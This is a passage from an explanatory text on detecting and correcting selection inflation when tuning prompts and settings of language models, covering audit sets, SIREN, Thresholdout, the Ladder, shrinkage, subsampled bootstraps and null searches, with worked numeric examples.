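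The result fits other evidence that classifiers have not overfitted ImageNet much, but it adds little to that evidence. The method also detected no overfitting in samples of training images about as large as the test set, even though the classifier had certainly fitted those images. Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be too weak at that sample size.

It would therefore be useless on 50 contest problems. It also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input, which isn't true when answers are sampled. A team that has templates can get much the same protection more simply by filling each template many times and averaging the results. If the original's numbers are a typical draw from the template, the average accuracy on the variants estimates what accuracy on the original would have been without any fitting to it.

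### Tuned prompts on harder versions of their tasks

GSM1k, GSM-Symbolic and the random-number questions all tested models with a standard prompt. Few studies directly measure how tuned configurations perform on changed problems. The closest is *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which compared three prompt optimizers on two tasks that come in several sizes. In one task, the model works out the full order of some objects from clues. In the other, it follows a series of swaps and says who ends up with which object.

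The optimizers tuned prompts on the three-object versions. Fu and colleagues then tested the prompts on held-out three-object problems and on seven-object problems, which have the same rules but require longer reasoning. TextGrad and REVOLVE are existing optimizers that rewrite a prompt in response to written feedback on its failures. TextReg, the new optimizer, discards feedback that applies only to particular examples and discourages edits that make the prompt much longer or narrower. The table averages the two tasks.

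| Prompt | Held-out three-object problems | Seven-object problems | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 87.8% | 42.0% | 41 tokens |
| TextGrad | 91.0% | 39.8% | 351 |
| REVOLVE | 88.9% | 43.9% | 131 |
| TextReg | 88.8% | 47.0% | 160 |

TextGrad's prompt gained the most on held-out problems from the source tasks, 3.2 points, so anyone choosing by the ordinary held-out check would have picked it. On the harder seven-object versions, however, it scored 2.2 points below the starting prompt. TextReg's prompt gained only 1.0 point on the source tasks but 5.0 on the harder versions.

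Fu and colleagues blame narrow rules that accumulate in a long prompt, such as an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables. The figures are consistent with this but do not isolate the cause, because the three-object scores come from Qwen2.5-7B, the model used in the search, and the seven-object scores are an average over two other models. Some of the lost gain may come from the change of model, if TextGrad's prompt suited Qwen2.5-7B better than the other two. The 2.2-point drop is also small enough to be noise.

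TextReg's advantage also depended on its larger search budget. Averaged over the five-object and seven-object versions and four test models, it beat TextGrad by 7.0 points, but it used about twice as many calls to the model that rewrites the prompt. When Fu and colleagues let TextGrad choose the best of eight rewrites at each step, which gave it slightly more calls than TextReg, the lead fell to 2.3 points. Much of the original failure on harder versions may therefore have come from accepting poor rewrites, which a larger budget can fix without any rule against narrow instructions.

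Another case comes from *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models, rewarding correct final answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH rose from 68.8% to 74.8% after training on the training problems, and to 74.4% after training on the test problems. Training on the test set gave no advantage, so this method memorised few answers, and a held-out set would show a sizeable gain.

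Chen and colleagues then trained a model on 2,000 problems from a narrow region of mathematics, chosen by text similarity, and tested it on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distance from that region. The trained model beat the untrained one by 17.5 points on the nearest set, but the gains on the other four were 0.75, 0, −1.25 and −2.5 points. They call this a performance inversion and conclude that narrow training can do harm, but the largest loss is only two problems out of 80, which does not establish harm. The disappearance of the gain outside the nearest set is well established, because 17.5 points is nearly four standard errors if a fifth of the answers changed. The untrained model also had more room to improve on the nearest set, where it scored 28.8%, against 42.5% to 47.5% on the others.

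Chen and colleagues also replaced a mathematical rule in some MATH problems with an invented one, for example by changing the order of operations. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% on these. They conclude that it recites what it has learned instead of reasoning from the stated rule. But they do not report the untrained model's score on the changed problems, so we can't tell whether training contributed to the drop or how much it improved performance on those problems.

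Variants can't reveal overfitting to a benchmark's general style, which is the main objection to them. The prompt to recheck any answer above 999, for example, would keep its whole gain on AIME problems with new names and numbers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the gain from narrow training disappeared only on problems from elsewhere in mathematics, so variants close to the 2,000 training problems would not have revealed the overfitting. A stable gain on variants shows that a configuration did not depend on the exact text of the search problems, but a separate suite is needed to test whether it depends on their style or area of mathematics.

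## Checks that use problems the search never saw

Reworded search problems keep the search set's mix of topics, so a configuration that won because it suited that mix will keep its gain on them. Other problems from the same source have a different mix. A team can measure how much of its reported gain is real by keeping some of these out of the search and using them once, at the end, which Hu and Tang call an audit.

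### The audit, step by step

1. Before the search, the team shuffles its whole pool of problems and puts some of them in an audit set.
2. It runs the search on the rest. The audit problems must not supply examples for the prompt, feedback to an optimizer or a reason to stop searching.
3. It freezes the choice by writing down the winner and the baseline in full, including the prompt, the model version and the number of samples.
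4. It runs both on every audit problem, with the same number of attempts each.
5. It reports the paired gain and its standard error next to the gain on the search set.

The search did not use the audit problems to choose the winner, so luck on them is as likely to lower the winner's score as to raise it, and the gain measured on them is correct on average.

The team should check whether any problem appears in both the search set and the held-out set. Hu and Tang found that 12 questions in one of their held-out sets also appeared verbatim in the pool that supplied their search problems. Removing them changed none of the main conclusions, but 12 copies in a set of 64 would matter. The team should also rerun the baseline alongside the winner. In Hu and Tang's runs, the same starting instruction scored from 61.0% to 64.3% on the same 600 GSM8K problems, so using a baseline score from an old log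 could create a false gain of about 3 points or hide a real one.

The team computes the standard error by subtracting the baseline's average score on each problem from the winner's, then dividing the standard deviation of these differences by √n. With one attempt per problem, this is the earlier paired formula, √((q − Δ²)/n).

Suppose the example team had set aside 64 problems. Both configurations solve 26 of them, the winner alone solves 10, the baseline alone solves 6, and both miss 22. The winner's gain is 4 problems out of 64, or 6.3 points, with a standard error of 6.2 points. The audit suggests that the 10-point gain on the search set was too high, but its 95% interval runs from −6 to +18 points, so it does not show that the winner beats the baseline.

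### How large an audit set needs to be

Hu and Tang tested audits of several sizes on their prompt-rewriting loops. For each run, they estimated how much the instruction in use after 19 rounds improved on the starting one, once from the loop's own search set and once from an audit set. They compared both estimates with the gain on 300 other held-out problems. The table gives errors in points, where the typical error is the square root of the average squared error. It omits the audits' average errors, which were all within 0.3 points of zero.

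| Problems in the search set | Loop's own report, average error | Loop's own report, typical error | 16-problem audit, typical error | 32-problem audit, typical error | 64-problem audit, typical error | 128-problem audit, typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +10.8 | 15.5 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 64 | +6.1 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| 256 | +1.8 | 4.7 | 12.3 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

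With 16 search problems, the loops overestimated gains by 10.8 points on average. An audit of any size removed this bias, and one with 64 problems cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The 64-problem audit took 128 evaluations, two per problem, a tenth of the 1,280 that the loop used to score candidates.

An audit helps most when the search set is small. With 256 search problems, the score reported by the loop had a typical error of 4.7 points, lower than a 64-problem audit's and about the same as a 128-problem audit's. The loop's score was still 1.8 points too high on average, and averaging over many runs would not remove that bias.

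The typical errors slightly overstate the audit's own error, because the 300 reference problems have sampling error too. If the gain has a variance of v per problem, the expected difference between an audit of m problems and the reference is √(v/m + v/300). A v of about 0.17 reproduces all four audit errors in the row for 16 search problems almost exactly. With that value, the audit's own error is about 5.2 points with 64 problems and 3.7 with 128, and it would fall to 2 with about 430.

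The average true gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so a single 64-problem audit often could not distinguish a useful change from a useless one. It would, however, have revealed the error in a reported gain of 25 points when the true gain was 2.

Setting problems aside also makes the search worse. Suppose a team has 90 older AIME problems and 20 configurations whose true accuracies have a spread of 3 points, and any two configurations differ on 10% of problems. Under the selection model used earlier, searching on all 90 problems gives a winner whose true accuracy is 4.4 points above the average configuration's. Searching on 30 and keeping 60 for the audit reduces that lead to 3.3 points, a loss of about 1 point, although searching on all 90 would take three times as many attempts. In return, the audit gives the team an estimate of the gain that selection hasn't inflated, whereas searching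 on all 90 would overstate the winner's lead by about 2.7 points.

### Single splits, repeated splits and nested resampling

The result of a single audit depends on which problems landed in which part, and repeating the split can reduce this luck. The team freezes a shortlist of candidates, divides a pool of fresh problems in half, picks the best candidate on one half and scores it on the other. It repeats this with many different divisions and averages the scores. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, which distinguishes a single winner from the tuner that found it, Zhang and colleagues compared one split with ten. The typical error was 1.28 points for one split and 0.56 for ten, each measured against the quantity that method was meant to estimate.

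The average estimates how well the rule "take the best of this shortlist on half the pool" does on new problems. It no longer describes a single configuration, because different splits may pick different candidates. The team also can't calculate a standard error from the spread of the ten results as if they were independent, because all ten splits use the same 64 problems.

Nested resampling repeats the search itself. The team divides its 90 problems into five groups of 18. For each group, it draws 30 of the other 72 problems, runs the whole 600-attempt search on them, and scores the winner and the baseline on the 18. This takes 3,000 attempts for the five searches and 180 for the scoring. The average gain over the baseline estimates how much a 600-attempt search on 30 problems improves scores on similar problems.

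| Method | Searches needed | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| One audit of the winner | 1 | This configuration |
| Repeated splits of a shortlist | 1 | A rule for choosing from this shortlist |
| Nested resampling | One per group | The tuner, run again on other problems |

A claim about a prompt optimizer, rather than about one prompt it found, needs nested resampling or at least several complete searches on different problems. These searches may return different configurations. If the chosen temperature jumps from 0.2 to 1.0 between groups of problems, for example, the search set is too small to determine it.

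### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues proposed a method, SIREN, that repeats the splits but not the search. It works as follows:

1. The tuner finishes, and the team freezes a shortlist of K candidates.
2. The team scores all K candidates on a separate pool of problems.
3. It divides the pool into two halves at random, one for weighting the candidates and one for scoring them.
4. On the first half, candidate k has accuracy Sₖ and receives the weight exp(Sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(Sⱼ/τ), a formula known as softmax. The number τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scorers. It is also called a temperature, but it has nothing to do with how the model samples its answers.
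5. On the second half, the team computes the weighted average of the candidates' accuracies.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 with other divisions (ten in the paper's experiments) and averages the results.

To build the confidence interval, SIREN computes how strongly each problem affects the final estimate. A problem affects it directly when it falls in the scoring half and through the weights when it falls in the other half. SIREN multiplies each problem's contribution by a random draw from a normal distribution, adds up the products and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the totals gives the interval. The repeats involve only arithmetic, so the team does not have to run the tuner again. SIREN does need more attempts than an audit of the winner and the baseline, because it scores the whole shortlist. Ten candidates on 64 problems take 640 attempts, against 128 for the audit.

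The main experiment is the MMLU-Pro one described earlier. Tuning with random search on its mathematics questions gave 44 cases, one for each combination of model and budget. For each case, Zhang and colleagues computed a reference score and compared several ways of reporting the result against it. They also checked whether each report matched the reference on whether the tuned system beat the default.

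| Reported score | Average difference from the reference | Same side of the default |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidate's score on the whole pool | +3.06 points | 21 of 44 |
| One split | +1.48 | 35 of 44 |
| Ten splits | +2.25 | 29 of 44 |
| SIREN | −0.01 | 42 of 44 |

The reference favours SIREN in two ways, so its win is less decisive than it looks. The first is the choice of target. With τ at 1, a 10-point lead raises a candidate's weight by only about 10%, so the reference is close to the plain average of the shortlist. Suppose one of ten candidates has a true accuracy of 40% and the other nine have 30%. The best candidate's weight is 10.9%, each of the others has 9.9%, and the weighted average is 31.1%. A team that deployed the best candidate and reported 40% would be right, but the comparison would count its report as almost 9 points too high. If the default scored 35%, the comparison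 would also count "tuning helped" as the wrong verdict.

Second, Zhang and colleagues computed the reference from 100,000 random splits of the same table of scores that SIREN had split ten times. SIREN's small error therefore mostly reflects the difference between ten splits and 100,000, and is not evidence about new problems.

Their appendix scores each method against a target that matches its own rule, over all 176 cases in mathematics and law. The average error is then 0.22 points for the best-score report and 0.24 for SIREN, and both are correct about whether the target beats the default in 165 cases. This suggests that much of the original 3.06 points came from comparing a rule that deploys the best candidate with one that deploys something close to a random candidate.

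The 0.22 points are not a fair measure of selection inflation either. This analysis treats a candidate's average over the whole observed table as its true accuracy. The best candidate's reported score is that same average, so by construction it cannot be inflated. The 0.22 points reflect only the small loss from picking a different candidate when the problems are redrawn. The results for the two split methods point to the same flaw. They are too low, by 0.66 points for one split and 0.44 for ten, because a candidate that beat its full-table average on one half must have fallen short of it on the other.

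The better estimate of the inflation is the 0.8-point gap, given earlier, between the best-score report and the ten-split report. This gap also includes the loss from choosing on half as many problems, so the inflation is probably a little smaller. About three quarters of the 3.06 points therefore reflect the difference between the best candidate and the average one.

Inflation was much larger in a simulation from the same paper. Zhang and colleagues made all the candidates equally good, so that every rule had the same target, and used a pool of 500 problems. With 50 candidates, the best score was 4.29 points too high on average, and an ordinary 95% interval around it contained the true value only 49.3% of the time. The interval was wide enough but was centred too high. SIREN's interval contained the true value 94.4% of the time, which is good evidence that SIREN removes large selection inflation.

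One experiment with SIREN compared 18 sampling temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.8, for a small model writing programs. The search kept the ten best temperatures on 100 tasks, and the reported scores came from another 64. Over 164 random divisions of the tasks, the best score was 2.6 points above the reference and fell on the correct side of the default's score in only 64 cases, compared with 115 for SIREN. Temperatures usually differ less in quality than prompts do, so luck probably accounts for more of the 2.6 points than it would in a prompt search, although the experiment does not separate luck from real differences in quality. SIREN was still wrong in 30% of cases, which is unsurprising for close comparisons on 64 tasks.

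A smaller τ would bring SIREN's target closer to what most teams do, which is take the top scorer. With τ = 0.02, a 10-point lead multiplies the weight by about 150. But the guarantee behind SIREN's interval requires weights that change smoothly, and when a rule takes only the top scorer, its weights change abruptly near ties. In another of the paper's simulations, intervals for that rule contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for softmax.

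SIREN also treats the shortlist as fixed, so its interval leaves out variation between searches. Zhang and colleagues examined this variation on law questions by running a small random search ten times, on five different search sets. On a separate set of 200 questions, the difference between the score of one search's weighted shortlist and the average score of the configurations the ten searches returned was −0.47 points (95% interval −2.98 to +1.89). Ten searches were too few to show whether one shortlist represents the tuner to within a point.

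### How an audit set wears out

An audit set becomes a second search set if the team uses it repeatedly to choose a configuration. Suppose the audit score is disappointing, so the team changes the search and audits a new winner on the same 64 problems. After ten rounds, it keeps the configuration with the best audit score. If all ten configurations are equally good and any two differ on 10% of problems, the formula used earlier implies that the best audit score will be about 4.3 points too high on average. The overestimate can be larger if the team also looks at which audit problems failed and adjusts the prompt to fix them.

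Using new problems for every audit would solve this, but hard contest problems are scarce. The alternative is to limit what the team learns from each audit.

Dwork and colleagues took this approach in their 2015 paper with an algorithm called Thresholdout. The team never sees the audit scores directly. It submits a configuration, and the algorithm compares its score on the search set with its score on the audit set:

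1. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold T, the algorithm returns the search score.
2. If they differ by more, it returns the audit score plus some random noise, and reduces a budget B by one.
3. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

With T at 4 points, the algorithm would return 60% for a configuration that scored 60% in the search and 58% in the audit, and roughly 52% for one that scored 63% and 52%. In the first case, the team learns only that the two scores roughly agree, so it has almost nothing to overfit to. The algorithm also adds noise to the comparison in step 1 so that no single audit problem can change the answers much, which prevents the team from working out individual results.

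The algorithm can check a very large number of submissions, because the number of audit problems it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But it can handle far fewer submissions that overfit the search set. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, points out that the limit on these overfit submissions is roughly the square of the audit set's size.

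These growth rates are useful for data sets with many thousands of examples, but not for contest problems. With the constants in the proof, keeping the answers for 20 configurations within 10 points takes about 1.1 million audit problems, even with a budget of one. If the team had fixed the 20 configurations in advance, the ordinary worst-case limit would require 334. Dwork and colleagues chose constants that were simple rather than tight, but tighter ones would not close a gap of that size.

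T is also hard to choose for a small set. Suppose the team compares gains over the baseline on 30 search problems and 64 audit problems, and 10% of answers differ from the baseline's. The two gains will typically differ by about 7 points even without overfitting. A threshold of 1 point would use up the budget almost immediately, and one of 15 points would miss most selection inflation. A one-sided version saves some of the budget by responding only when the search gain is higher.

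Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked on the same problem for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many times and see a public score after each attempt. Their algorithm reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a step size η, and then rounds it to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With η at 5 points, a series of audits would look like this:

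| Submission | Real audit score | Score the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 50% |
| First change | 52% | 50% |
| Second change | 57% | 55% |
| Third change | 59% | 55% |
| Fourth change | 62% | 60% |

A team that tries to raise its score one problem at a time gets no feedback, because one problem in 64 is only 1.6 points, which is less than the Ladder's step size. In Blum and Hardt's experiments, an attack designed to exploit the public scores quickly made an ordinary leaderboard inaccurate, but caused only a small bias in the Ladder. On real submissions from a competition with little overfitting, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly. Blum and Hardt also give a version without a step size, which reveals a score only when the improvement is statistically significant.

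The proof relies on counting the paths that an adaptive search could follow, as in the worst-case limit described earlier. This count grows slowly with the number of submissions because the Ladder's score can improve at most 1/η times. For 1,000 submissions to a 64-problem audit set, steps of 5 points reduce the count from about 2^6,000 with ordinary scores to 2^358. For 20 submissions, Blum and Hardt's bound offers no benefit, since it is 2^234 and the count with ordinary scores is only 2^114. Even with 1,000 submissions, guaranteeing errors below 10 points would take about 50,000 problems, because the step size accounts for 5 of the 10 points. The protection also weakens if one person uses several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A similar problem arises when several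 colleagues audit their own configurations on the same problems and share what they learn.

SparseValidate, a second algorithm from Dwork and colleagues, suits a small audit set best. It answers only yes or no. For example, the team asks whether the new configuration beats the baseline in a paired test, and a colleague who holds the audit problems reveals only the answer. If the team stops at the first yes, it has seen only noes before each question, and it learns so little from them that later questions are no more likely to produce a false yes than questions fixed in advance. The chance of a false yes in ten audits is then at most the sum of the ten separate chances, so running each test at the 0.5% level keeps the total at or below 5%.

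Suppose 16 of the 64 answers differ between the two configurations. For a single audit at the 5% level, the new configuration must win at least 12 of those 16 problems, a gain of 12.5 points. At the stricter 0.5% level, it must win at least 14, a gain of 18.8 points. Most hyperparameter searches produce much smaller real gains than these, so a team with 64 audit problems will probably fail both tests and will need more problems to confirm a gain of a few points.

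## Checks computed from the search record

A team that used all its problems in the search has none left for an audit, but it still has the search record. In the example search, the record is a table with 30 rows for the problems and 20 columns for the configurations. Each cell is 1 if the configuration solved the problem and 0 if it didn't. The column averages are the search scores. The cells also show which configurations solved the same problems, so the team can estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck. It has to save the cells because it can't recover them from the 20 averages.

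### Shrinking the winner's lead

The shrinkage factor, s²/(s² + e²), is the fraction of the winner's measured lead that is likely to be real. The team can estimate the true spread s and the unshared error e from the table:

1. For every pair of configurations, find the share of problems on which they disagree. Half the average share, divided by the number of problems, is roughly e².
2. Compute the variance of the 20 search scores, which estimates s² + e².
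3. Subtract e² to get s², and treat a negative result as zero.
4. Multiply the winner's lead over the average configuration by s²/(s² + e²).

In the running example, two configurations disagree on 10% of the problems and e is 4.1 points. If the 20 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 25, of which 16.7 is noise and 8.3 is real. The shrinkage factor is then 8.3/25, or 0.33, so a winner that scored 10 points above the average configuration is probably about 3.3 points better than average.

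That estimate is rough, because a variance computed from 20 scores is typically off by about a third. If the variance had come out at 17 or 33 instead of 25, the estimated real lead would have been 0.2 or 4.9 points, respectively.

Hu and Tang applied the method to their prompt-rewriting loops, estimating the factor at each round from the rounds so far. In runs where they had also scored every candidate on held-out questions, the winners' average lead on 16 questions differed from their average held-out lead by 5.0 points, and shrinkage brought it to within 0.6 points. Estimates of the factor from single runs were much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

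They then used it to correct the total gain that each loop reported. Across 151 runs with 16 search problems, the correction cut the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7 and the typical error from 15.5 to 10.7, the same as a 16-problem audit. With 64 search problems, the typical error also fell, from 9.0 to 7.6. With 256, it rose slightly, from 4.7 to 5.3, because there was little inflation to remove.

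The average error is small because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. With 16 problems and greedy acceptance, the corrected gain in individual settings ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. Shrinkage reduced the gain too much on TREC, where the early changes were large real improvements, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K.

The remaining errors come largely from the current prompt's luck, which affects all the candidates in a round equally. If that prompt scored 6 points too low on the search problems by chance, the measured gains of all four candidates are 6 points too high. This changes neither the spread of the candidates' scores nor the number of problems on which they disagree, which are the two quantities used in the estimate. Shrinkage reduces the winner's lead over its round's average but doesn't change that average, which includes the full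 6-point error. In Hu and Tang's runs, this shared error made up 40% to 56% of the noise variance in a measured gain, so the method could not detect about half of the noise.

### A bootstrap with fewer problems

Shrinkage assumes that the true accuracies follow a normal curve. A bootstrap avoids this assumption by repeating the selection on resampled versions of the recorded results. The ordinary version draws 30 problems with replacement from the original 30. It recomputes all 20 scores on this resample, picks the configuration with the highest score, and subtracts that configuration's score on the original problems from its score on the resample. The average difference over thousands of resamples estimates how much selection inflates the winner's score.

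The bootstrap underestimates this when configurations are nearly tied in true accuracy, because it treats the observed scores as true accuracies even though luck has already spread them out. If two equally good configurations scored 60% and 50%, the bootstrap treats the gap as real, and the 60% configuration wins most resamples without any new luck.

Suppose all 20 configurations are equally good. Under the selection model, each resampled score then contains noise from the original search, with spread e, plus noise from resampling, with the same spread. The combined spread is √2 × e, so the resample's winner leads by κ × √2 × e. On average, half of that lead comes from the resampling noise, so the ordinary bootstrap estimates the inflation as κ × e/√2, which is 71% of the true value. Adding problems doesn't change this percentage, because both kinds of noise shrink at the same rate.

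Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use resamples of only m problems out of N. Smaller resamples contain more fresh luck, which swamps the accidental gaps between tied configurations. A factor then scales the result back to the full set:

correction = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score in the resample − the same configuration's score on all N problems).

They prove that this removes the leading part of the inflation as N grows, provided that m also grows but becomes a vanishing fraction of N. They set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for 500 problems and 21 for 30, so m is not a small fraction of N on small sets. By the same calculation as before, the method recovers 1/√(1 + m/N) of the inflation when all configurations are equally good, or 77% when m is 21 and N is 30. If the true inflation is 7.6 points, the correction is about 5.8, compared with 5.4 from the ordinary bootstrap.

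A smaller m would recover more of the inflation among tied configurations, but it also hides real differences. One of Xu and colleagues' simulations compared two systems with a true gap of 10 points on a 500-problem test. The better one nearly always won, so the winner's score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points with m at 268 and about 0.8 with m at 41.

Xu and colleagues designed the method for public leaderboards. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 173 systems and 500 tasks. Two systems tied for the top score of 79.2%, and the correction lowered both scores by 0.90 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points.

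The corrections were tested by splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranking the systems on one half and rescoring the top one on the other. The top score was too high by 2.38 points on average across the benchmarks, and the correction cut the average error to 0.73. These averages measure bias over many splits, and any single corrected score is much less accurate. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true accuracies were known, the correction reduced the average error from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error of a single score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. The ordinary bootstrap left an average error of 0.46.

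Two of the benchmarks had only 50 tasks, so the half used for ranking had 25, close to the size of a contest search set. On the airline customer-service benchmark, the top score was 4.4 points too high and the method subtracted 5.9. On the instruction-following benchmark, it was 7.8 points too high and the method subtracted 4.6. A correction of several points on 30 problems could easily be wrong by 2 or 3 points.

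A team can use the method on its own search if the record meets the same conditions as a leaderboard:

- Every configuration has a result on every problem. A search that drops weak configurations early leaves empty cells, and the missing scores are not missing at random.
- The problems are independent draws from one source, so several versions of one problem should enter or leave a resample together.
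- The team fixed the list of configurations before it saw any scores. A grid or a random search qualifies. In an adaptive search, a different set of problems would have led to different configurations, and resampling the rows can't reproduce the columns that the search would have tried.

### How often the winner falls below the median

Investment firms face the same selection problem when they test thousands of trading rules on past prices and keep the most profitable. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposed a check that also needs only the table. It estimates how often the configuration that scores best on one half of the data scores below the median configuration on the other half.

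Suppose a team tried four configurations on 40 problems and cut the problems into four blocks of ten. The cells show how many problems each configuration solved:

| Configuration | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 23 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 22 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four. For each, the team picks the winner on the chosen blocks and ranks it on the other two:

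| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Scores on the other two blocks | Winner's rank there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, with 14 | A 11, B 12, C 10, D 10 | 2nd of 4 |
| 1 and 3 | B, with 15 | A 14, B 8, C 13, D 9 | 4th |
| 1 and 4 | A, with 14 | A 11, B 14, C 13, D 9 | 3rd |
| 2 and 3 | B, with 14 | A 14, B 9, C 10, D 13 | 4th |
| 2 and 4 | A, with 14 | A 11, B 15, C 10, D 13 | 3rd |
| 3 and 4 | B, with 12 | A 14, B 11, C 13, D 12 | 4th |

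The winner falls below the median in five of the six splits, so the estimated probability of overfitting is 83%. A has the best total, but this table gives no reason to expect it to stay ahead. If D is the baseline, the team can also count the splits in which the winner loses to D on the other blocks, here four of the six.

Real analyses use more blocks. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16, which give 12,870 splits. With 30 problems, ten blocks of three give 252 splits, but these all reuse the same problems, so they aren't 252 independent experiments. Bailey and colleagues use blocks to keep neighbouring trading days together. Contest problems have no such order, but blocks can still keep several versions of one problem on the same side of a split.

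One of Bailey and colleagues' examples is close to ordinary hyperparameter tuning. They generated 1,000 days of random prices and tried 8,800 combinations of a monthly trading rule's four settings. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 1.27, although the prices had no pattern to exploit. When they added a monthly pattern to the prices, the best combination scored 1.54. The two scores are similar, but the estimated probability of overfitting was 55% for the random prices and 13% for the prices with the pattern.

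Pure luck should give about 50% on average, because a winner on one half is then equally likely to have any rank on the other. Bailey and colleagues also report values near 100% for a simulated search among 100 worthless strategies, but this is because they adjusted every strategy to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole period. A strategy that did well in one half therefore had to do badly in the other.

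Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a search whose value is above 5%, which is too strict for small reasoning searches. Suppose 20 configurations have a true spread of 3 points, and any two of them disagree on 10% of problems. Under the selection model, the winner on 15 problems falls below the median on the other 15 about a third of the time, even though choosing it is better than choosing at random. With a spread of 10 points, this happens about 2% of the time. The value is also high when all the configurations are equally good, as Bailey and colleagues note, so a high value does not mean that the chosen configuration is bad.

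The check's value also depends on which configurations are in the table. Leaving out failed trials makes it too low. Adding very weak configurations also makes it too low, because they lower the median that the winner has to beat. A prompt search that produced several very bad rewrites will therefore look safer than it is. For searches that learn from their own scores, Bailey and colleagues say each column should be the final result of one complete search, so the check needs several runs of an optimizer such as GEPA. They also warn against choosing the search method with the lowest value, which would turn the check into another search score.

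### Running the search where nothing can improve

A null search is a run of the same search procedure in which no real improvement is possible. Any gain from it is due to chance, so the team can compare that gain with the one from its actual search.

For a search over numeric settings, the team can run the baseline 20 times in place of the 20 configurations. If two runs of the baseline disagree on a third of the problems, the best of the 20 runs will beat a run chosen in advance by about 14 points on average, which is more than the winner's 10-point gain in the example.

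One null search gives only one noisy number, but the team can simulate many without running each one. It can run the baseline 20 times on each of the 30 problems, for 600 attempts in total, and save the results. A program can then simulate any number of null searches by drawing a saved result at random for each copy of the baseline on each problem. If only 5% of the simulated searches show a gain as large as the real one, luck in the sampled answers is an unlikely explanation for the real gain.

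This null doesn't account for luck in the choice of problems, because copies of the baseline all have the same strengths. Different prompts may vary in how well they handle geometry, for example, and some will then score higher on a search set with a lot of it. Twenty different configurations that are equally good overall could therefore produce a larger false gain than 20 copies. At temperature 0 the copies would give almost identical answers, so the null gain would be close to zero even if the real search had overfitted badly.

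A search that rewrites prompts needs a different null. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, propose rerunning the loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. They also calculate how many changes a useless loop should accept. Suppose that every proposal is exactly as good as the starting prompt, that the scores are independent, and that the loop keeps any proposal that beats the best score so far. The first proposal beats the starting prompt half the time. The second has to be the best of three scores, which happens a third of the time, and so on. For 25 proposals the expected number of accepted changes is

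1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/26 ≈ 2.9,

and for 99 proposals it is 4.2. The score on the search set rises at each accepted change, while the score on fresh problems stays the same on average. A log with three accepted improvements in 25 attempts is therefore no evidence that the loop works. Ties make the number a little lower on a small set, and so does a stricter acceptance rule.

Chen and colleagues also examined 90 studies of systems described as self-improving, and only 60% of them reported results on tasks not used for selection. For many of the others, comparing the log with a null like this one is almost the only check a reader can make.

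*Phantom Gains* shows how large an apparent gain on contest problems can be without any training. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own solutions for three rounds, and put an untrained copy through the same evaluation, drawing 128 answers to each of the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. A statistic from earlier work counts a problem as newly reachable if the model never solved it before training and solved it at least once afterwards. By this measure, the untrained copy gained 7 of the 25 problems it had not solved the first time (28%), solving each of the seven in only one of 128 answers.

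Requiring two correct answers instead of one eliminated the untrained copy's gain in that one comparison. But each of the study's training runs began with its own evaluation of the untrained model, giving 11 evaluations and 110 ordered pairs. Across all the pairs, the untrained model still gained 5.8% of its unsolved problems under the stricter rule. One of the self-training methods had gained 4.8%, which looked like a small real improvement over a null of zero but is no improvement over a null of 5.8%. With only four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimated null could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, and the estimate became reasonably stable only with nine.

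Results changed between runs even with a single answer per problem at temperature 0. Between two runs on 200 competition problems, the untrained model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time, the share of changed results fell from 8% to 2%, which supports Hu and Tang's guess that most such changes come from how the server groups requests.

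The study concerns training, not tuning, and its 110 pairs reuse 11 evaluations of the same 60 problems, so they carry less information than 110 independent pairs would. Its practical lesson still applies to a hyperparameter search. A team needs several repetitions of the null before it can compare anything with it, and it already has them if it reruns its baseline with every search.

### Neighbouring settings

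Temperatures of 0.4 and 0.6 should give similar accuracy, so a high score at 0.6 is more believable if the scores on either side are also high. Here are two invented searches on 30 problems, each with the same winner:

| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated peak | 47% | 47% | 60% | 50% | 47% |
| Plateau | 50% | 57% | 60% | 57% | 50% |

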